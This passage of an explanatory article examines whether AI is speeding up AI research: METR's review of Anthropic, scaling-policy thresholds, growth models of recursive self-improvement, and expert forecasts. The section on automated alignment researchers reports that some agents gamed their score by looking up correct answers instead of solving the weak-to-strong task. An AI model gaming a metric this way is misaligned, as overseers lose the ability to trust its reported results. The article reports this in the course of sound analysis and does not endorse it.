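Readers can see the benchmark trend and compare part of it with public models, but they cannot test the three unreleased models, follow the reasoning behind the 80% figure, or examine why METR saw no bottlenecks. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together, so a second team might have read it differently. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

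Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. McCandlish called this a trade-off and acknowledged that it makes METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, because a list of which uses of AI help research most would be valuable to any competitor. But the redactions also make the published evidence an unfair sample, because the details Anthropic removed as most useful to rivals are probably also those that bear most directly on why the company has sped up. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but only the part it was allowed to show. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

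McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration within weeks. He said the analysis would also cover where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it should have as its models become more capable.

### How Anthropic's own assessments have changed

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

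According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next report rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. The company's models had become too good for its best tests to measure. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR reviewed this report too and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

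The factor of two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it is part of the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company's latest filing says it has done so.

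When METR used Anthropic's private numbers, the acceleration was 1.97, so the company's earlier statement that it was below a factor of two was only just true. The confidence interval on METR's published estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the real figure is above or below 2. The second part of the threshold is even harder to measure, because it depends on the same kind of attribution as the 80% estimate.

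### How much do AI systems lead?

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which could bias the result if the models overrate what AI contributed. The figure also measures the share of work Claude led, not how much that work contributed to progress. Tuning the settings of a training run, for example, may take a lot of work but matter less than one decision about what to train.

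On 6 September, OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

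That figure is compatible with a large saving in labour. If a researcher spends half an hour correcting an agent during an eight-hour task, the agent still saves about 94% of the researcher's time. But the intern's success rate is not the rate for an agent working alone. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without help, and a project of several weeks would contain many points at which the agent might need it.

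### Giving agents a research question and no help

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers during training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model usage to investigate the questions and write up the results.

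The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the two original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents were weak in research judgement, both in choosing which directions to follow and in giving up on those that weren't working. The researchers got a similar result when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem was not unique to Claude.

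Two cases can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. Agents that produce an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and even agents with a 78% success rate would do so in about one in 20 experiments. The judges also set a demanding standard. They knew the questions unusually well, which helps them find errors but may make them harsh on an approach unlike their own. NeurIPS itself rejects about three quarters of submissions. The observation about the agents' judgement is therefore more useful than the score of zero out of two, because it concerns how they worked. Anthropic has since released better models, and METR's assessment covered internal ones that are better still.

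Agents have done far better when the research question came with a score. Anthropic gave such a question to what it calls automated alignment researchers (2026), which were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They had to find ways of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, an experimental stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

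PGR = (P − W) / (S − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and P is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the weak model's labels. A method that does no better than the weak teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as training on correct labels scores 1.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of working with known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days. There were more agents than researchers, and they could share findings and test far more variants than two people could. Even so, the agents produced a real research result largely without guidance.

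However, the agents' best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Some agents also tried to get a high score without solving the problem, for example by running programs to find out which answers were right instead of relying on the weak teacher. And people had made an important research decision in advance by giving each agent a different starting point, because agents without one tended to settle on similar ideas.

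A-Evolve-Training, the unattended system that learned not to rely on its own development score, was also a success, and learning this took a modest form of research judgement. But it had a fixed goal and an external test to check the score against. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an interesting result, and they had no metric to show when their work was unproductive.

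### How a laboratory can speed up when its agents can't work alone

An agent that gives up on failed research directions sooner can try more of them, which makes it more likely to find one that works. Suppose an agent has six days, each direction has a 20% chance of working, and one day of experiments is enough to tell whether it works. An agent that drops each failure after one day can try six directions and has a 74% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8⁶). An agent that spends three days on each can try only two and has a 36% chance.

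The two agents may be equally good at programming. A person who looks at the results each evening and stops the failures could raise the second agent's chance from 36% to 74% in a few minutes a day. If this person could also pick directions with a 40% chance of working, the agent's chance would rise to 95%. The agent would still do almost all the work, so the person's contribution would barely show up in a count of lines of code or hours.

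METR's results and those of Kirgis and colleagues can both be right because the effect of an agent's speed depends on the judgement directing it. At Anthropic, experienced researchers choose the directions and Claude carries them out, so each hour of good judgement now leads to many more experiments. Without an experienced researcher, the agent finishes a bad plan sooner. A benchmark of well-specified tasks can't measure this difference because whoever wrote the tasks has already chosen the direction.

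Anthropic describes the gap in similar terms, comparing AI progress with an employee's career. A new employee fixes a broken button, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude does well when the experiment is already specified, but the company reported in June that large gaps remained in choosing goals, both in engineering and in research. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei still held in an essay on 30 November that AI couldn't yet build its own successor, though he thought it might soon.

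Research judgement is harder to train than coding because feedback comes more slowly. A test can grade a program in seconds, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even a large laboratory makes a limited number of these decisions a year. Laboratories can train models on their records of which proposals researchers approved, which experiments they stopped early, and how the rest turned out. They can also let agents practise on small problems where a full project takes hours.

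An agent can partly make up for poor judgement by running many experiments. If each experiment costs little, the agent can try a hundred directions, most of them bad, and keep the one that works, as the automated alignment researchers did. This gets expensive as experiments grow. A laboratory can afford only a few full-sized training runs a year, so it still depends on somebody choosing those runs well.

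## Would the remaining limits stop an intelligence explosion or only slow it?

As long as people have to choose the large training runs, the time they take limits how much AI can speed up a laboratory. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster. The project then takes 28 days, 20 for the unchanged work and 8 for the rest, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project would run at most 5 times as fast.

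This cap rises as people's share of the work shrinks, from 10 when they do 10% of the work to 100 when they do 1%. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the cap much more than automating the first few, and a laboratory can keep accelerating as AI takes over more of the remaining work.

The arithmetic assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they change the mix when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) examined this in a July analysis of the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported. If extra code is of little use without more planning and interpretation, researchers will use the time they save on coding for those tasks. Code output would then have risen eightfold only if coding had become at least 23 times faster. If extra code is valuable on its own, a smaller speed-up would account for the same rise.

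### Does better software find the next improvement faster?

Economists often describe research with a growth model of this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^c

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and R is research effort. The exponent b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better, and c sets how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, R^c/A^b. If R stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress took more and more research.

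AI could break the pattern by supplying the research effort itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R grows in step with A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate A^(c−b), which rises as software improves only if c is greater than b. With b at 1 and c at 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the fifth would take about 7. With c at 0.8, progress would slow, with each doubling taking about 15% longer than the last.

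Past growth rates give an estimate of the ratio c/b. When software improves at a steady rate, growing effort must exactly offset growing difficulty, so c/b equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have roughly tripled every year, which puts the ratio at about 1, the threshold.

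Other estimates of software progress in the same paper would change the ratio substantially. One study found a 1.5-fold yearly gain for small models, which would make the ratio 0.37. Another found a tenfold gain across all stages of training, which would make it 2.1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a similarly wide range in 2025, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. Research effort is just as hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't say how large the share was.

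The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. That would mean b is above zero, which people who expect an explosion also accept. The disagreement is about whether c is larger than b.

### Would a shortage of chips cap the gains?

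Replacing R with A assumes that AI labour alone can do research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A constant-elasticity production function describes how far one can stand in for the other. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI, both as multiples of today's amounts. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 2/(1/E + 1/L), so with compute fixed at 1, research output can at most double however large L gets. At σ = 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the limit is (½)^(−4), or 16 times today's output.

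With compute fixed, output rises by these factors:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 50 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 32 | no limit |

A small difference in elasticity has a large effect in the long run but a much smaller one at first. A laboratory whose AI systems had multiplied its labour by 10 would see gains of 1.8, 2.7 or 3.2, depending on the elasticity. If it measured progress as roughly as laboratories do now, it could easily mistake one of these gains for another.

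In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity by checking whether four AI laboratories shifted their spending towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers. Comparing total compute with labour gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could replace compute quite easily. When they accounted for experiments at the scale of the best models taking more compute every year, the estimate fell to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, so this is effectively zero, and extra researchers would be useless without extra chips.

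The estimates conflict because they rest on different assumptions about experiments. If results from small models usually hold for large ones, a laboratory can test many ideas on a fixed set of chips, and extra labour helps a lot. If only experiments near full size are informative, the supply of chips limits how much extra labour can help. Data from four companies over a few years can't settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

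Even if AI researchers couldn't substitute for compute at all (an elasticity of zero), research would still grow as fast as its compute, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Software improvements may also need larger training runs to be useful. Past improvements have helped large models more than small ones, and in an extreme case described in the paper, better algorithms stop helping once training compute stops growing. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large models simply because they expected to build large models. If chips became scarce, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small models.

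### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the human workforce and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their basic loop, research effort improves software, better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first changes by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1.

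The first link is the ratio c/b, which they set at 1. For the second, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To close the loop, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The third link is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI barely helped engineers then and makes them four times as productive now, as Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48% instead of the required 100%, and the loop's strength would be 0.56.

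Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the present strength below 0.56. But the estimate for the first link may be too low. If software has improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same calculation gives 1.2, which would mean the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

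The paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If the chips in a training run spend half their time on useful calculation, better code can at most double their output. Similarly, if a model's training cost has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them, it can at most halve the total. During a growth spurt, the loop's strength is above 1, but measuring it then wouldn't show how long the spurt would last.

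### Reasons to expect the loop to fade

The futurist Ramez Naam, who is more sceptical, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where the threshold is 1. The method of Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar result with a lower estimate of how much AI helps. A 1.4-fold productivity gain, the low end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey this year, would put the strength at 0.14.

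Naam's main evidence for a weak loop is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's software tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but it is good evidence that real research is harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because a model that needs occasional help can still save researchers most of their time.

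Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI will become central to building AI but expects friction to use up much of the gain. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires a loop that runs on its own, produces bigger improvements each time, and doesn't lose efficiency, and he doubts all three conditions. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at something else.

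If a laboratory loses 30% of every improvement, the right-hand side of the growth equation becomes 0.7A^(1−b)R^c. Progress is 30% slower, but it still accelerates whenever c exceeds b. A loss that grows with the size of the effort lowers c and can stop the acceleration. Lambert makes the stronger claim that more agents and more compute bring more loss and repetition.

Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, he quotes the claim that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence because patent counts are a poor measure of discovery, and the human researchers behind them weren't getting smarter with each patent. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. But on an index like Epoch's, a straight line already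 corresponds to exponential growth in the computing power and software efficiency behind the models.

An experiment by METR supports the idea that adding more agents brings rapidly diminishing returns. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each additional 1% of speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised record. The models found some gains cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

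*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people. More copies of the robot don't help once those apples are gone, but a better robot might reach higher branches. The experiment is therefore evidence against an explosion driven by more copies of the same agent, but weaker evidence about one driven by better agents.

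### The case for an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the opposing case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI could do all the work of AI research, they argue, progress would first jump because the AI workforce would be far larger and faster than the human one. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on whether AI researchers improved faster than the remaining problems got harder. Eth and Davidson compare past software progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns.

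Their argument avoids Naam's objection about short research tasks because it starts after AI has learned to do long ones. It also means that a loop too weak to sustain itself today could become strong enough later. This is because better software increases only the part of research labour done by AI, which after full automation is all research labour. Davidson and Houlden guessed in 2025 that a software explosion had a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, but only a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years.

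In 2025 Patel called one route to rapid take-off "super implausible", but he now argues that take-off could be fast. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from struggling with four-digit addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. He says that persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas help in both fields, and that models can practise both on problems with checkable answers. Today's models work about 10 times as fast as people and never stop, so Patel estimates that one automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human researcher.

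Even if Patel is right about the labour, how much it raises research output depends on compute. Fifty times the labour on the same chips raises output 2-fold, 4.5-fold or 7-fold at the three elasticities in the table. AI research can also be checked mainly at small scale, because testing a training method for the largest models requires a very expensive run, whereas checking a mathematical proof takes little compute.

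In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord raises a different problem for the most extreme scenarios. When c is greater than b, the growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date, but only because it assumes that better software adds to research effort immediately. In reality, a laboratory has to train the next model first. Ord shows that the growth curve can't approach a vertical line unless the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

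A minimum training time rules out a mathematical singularity, because software efficiency would stay finite at every date, but it still allows growth that most people would call an explosion. If each generation took three months, and four successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would grow faster than exponentially and rise 1,024-fold in a year.

### Does METR's November evidence change the inputs?

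METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra uses this estimate to infer how much AI must be helping the researchers. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, and METR found that compute had not grown faster than before. If the two used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a software speedup of 2 to 3 times.

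She then assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so she raises her estimate of the current multiplier to perhaps 10. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff report, though neither number is precise and Cotra's depends heavily on her assumptions.

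The same reasoning gives a rough test of the compute bottleneck. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, AI labour could at most double research output, and software progress would be at most about twice as fast (with c at 1). This rules out a threefold increase, so METR's central estimate counts against a severe bottleneck, provided that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration. If Ord's lower figure of 1.4 for overall progress is right, software progress needs to be only 1.8 times as fast, which an elasticity of 0.5 allows. METR's own range includes both cases, since its estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

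Some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute, which has grown even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR's finding about training compute answers part of this objection. But a laboratory can also speed up by giving its researchers more chips for experiments, and readers can't tell from the published evidence how much that contributed.

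A doubling of progress alone doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a loop can also begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Whether the loop has passed the threshold depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions, a 12-fold gain in productivity meets their threshold only if it came within about 16 index points of the starting model. Opus 4.8 had already gained those 16 points, and Anthropic's newest models are more capable. The average gain per point since early 2025 is therefore probably still below the threshold, even if the staff's estimate is accurate.

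The recent trend could be steeper than that average. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. The step between those models exceeded the threshold if they are fewer than 4.5 points apart, but it was only about half as strong as needed if the gap is 9 points. Informal polls can't support a firm conclusion, but the comparison shows how quickly the answer could change. METR's evidence makes a strong loop more plausible than it was when Naam and Lambert wrote, and it weakens Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating.

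### Where machine learning's weaknesses enter the model

The need for data weakens the link from better software to more capable models. If a shortage of suitable data meant that doubling software efficiency added 3 index points instead of 4.5, each point would have to raise research effort by about 23% instead of 15% to sustain acceleration. How likely this is depends on where past progress came from, which is disputed. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, which would ease the shortage. Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. If he is right, the loop needs AI to produce good data as well as good algorithms.

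Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists hope automated researchers will get around the data shortage by developing a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and so needs only a little human data for each new field. Such a method would probably require a new approach to learning.

Forgetting has a milder effect. If a laboratory loses a fixed share of what its agents learn, progress slows by that share but the threshold does not change. Like the wait for retraining, this delays an explosion without preventing one. Forgetting would be more serious if each generation had more to relearn than the last, because the loss would then grow with A and act like a higher b.

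The main effect of brittleness is that people still have to do some of the work. For example, if people have to monitor long training runs, and this makes up 5% of the original work, the speed-up can't exceed 20-fold. This cap disappears if later models learn to do the monitoring. Retrying failed tasks also uses more compute, which matters little if labour can replace compute but a lot if it can't.

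Weak evaluators are the most likely of these limitations to stop the acceleration, because they do more harm as improvements get smaller. In the earlier example with 100 candidate changes, the testing needed grew much faster than the gains shrank. The extra testing raises b in the growth model and uses chips that may already be scarce. Unless testing improves at a similar pace, adding AI researchers mainly produces more proposals without a way to tell which are better.

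Poor transfer between users has little effect on the core loop, but it does affect a slower loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips and data. It also affects which abilities accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere, and show that the narrow abilities can accelerate by themselves.

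That separation might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its weights while in use. The remaining weaknesses would then be much easier to fix.

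## What do researchers forecast, and how have earlier claims about limits fared?

Nobody can yet measure the self-improvement loop well enough to calculate a date, so most published dates are personal judgements. Some people who run AI research think AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, while experts in a 2026 survey expect AI that outperforms most professionals around 2050. The two groups answered different questions, and some of the answers were given years apart.

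### Who expects self-improvement soon

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He argued for slowing down, hoping to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This suggests he doesn't think those levels are decades away. He had argued in January that AI powerful enough to transform the world could be two years off, Semafor reported.

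In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says internal results give him a "strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He gives no date more specific than "the next few years", though OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. He has doubts, because current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others and researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. He also expects progress to depend increasingly on whether people can monitor the models, so a laboratory might know how to build the next system but consider it too dangerous to build.

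In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" (quoted by akiranin in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*). He gave about 30% for 2027. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) compares such a system to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head, and acknowledges that no technology of this kind has ever existed.

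Clark and Pachocki also wrote a paper about the possibility with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 18 others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). They cite "tentative extrapolations" in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and estimate that at that level of skill, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

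The paper treats an explosion as possible but not certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the reservations: a shortage of computing power, work that proves hard to automate, diminishing returns, and long training runs. The economic models include the same frictions. Davidson and Eth, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the Forethought case for a software explosion, so the paper is partly a wider endorsement of an existing argument, not independent confirmation of it.

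The view is also common among staff at AI laboratories. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, interpret the letter as a claim that full automation is close.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic then moved some forecasts earlier. Patel, quoted by Salvaggio, predicted that month that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away", and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030 or sooner. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. His forecast, reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, was that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the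 end of that year.

Todd's date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. According to Stan, the share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 90% around September 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches it around January 2027. Neither curve allows for the last 10% of the work being much harder than the first 90%.

### Who disagrees, and which limits they rely on

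Peter Bentley told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He points out that programs have refined their own performance for decades, for example in evolutionary computation, without causing an intelligence explosion. He thinks the hard part is doing the research for a more powerful successor without human expertise and physical infrastructure. Anthropic partly agrees about the infrastructure. Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in June that chips, power grids and bandwidth may now limit progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The two sides disagree about how far software can improve before those limits take effect.

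Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but didn't join their paper, objects to the kind of data that language models learn from. He calls these models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). One of his arguments compares their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone. That is about as much as Qwen3's training data, whose 36 trillion tokens come to about 108 trillion bytes at about three bytes each. LeCun concludes that text omits most of what people know about the physical world, and that AI needs to learn to predict events in that world and use the predictions to plan.

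The comparison counts bytes, and much visual data is repetitive because one moment looks very much like the next. But LeCun is right that some knowledge is hard to get from text, and robots still lag far behind language models. His argument is stronger against superintelligence than against self-improving software, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and code, and a system could do much of it without knowing how to perform physical tasks.

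Gary Marcus bases his case mainly on distribution shift. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. He also questions the companies' motives, and called Anthropic's proposal for a possible pause, made before its share offering, a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". Even if that criticism is fair, it doesn't show whether the company's forecasts are accurate.

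At the end of 2024, Marcus made one of his doubts easy to check by betting Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. Brundage therefore breaks even if his chance of winning is about 91%.

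Other researchers have milder doubts. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, write that self-improvement "may take time to fully achieve" and recommend building systems that do research with people. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that a self-improvement loop exists but estimates that it is far too weak to sustain itself. CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop describes a similar division among observers in general. Some see the use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

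### What the surveys asked

The most quoted sceptical figure comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was about a method and included no date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect such a system by 2030 through a new method. What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning were months old when the report appeared, and respondents may not have had them in mind.

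In its 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, the research group AI Impacts asked how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In total, 53% gave it at least an even chance, including the 24% of respondents who chose the middle answer, "about even chance". The Future of Life Institute described this result as 53% thinking an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely, but a respondent could accept the argument without expecting AI to do nearly all research soon, or ever.

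AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. The survey therefore records what researchers thought before the developments that most influenced Clark and Todd.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) expects it in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

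Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In July 2026 their combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. The weakly general AI has to pass tests that include a Turing test and playing an old video game. The general AI also has to assemble a complicated model car, so a shortage of good robots could delay that milestone even if AI had long since taken over AI research.

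The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone closer to the self-improvement loop: the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). One reason was a shorter estimated doubling time for METR's time horizons.

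### Why the dates differ

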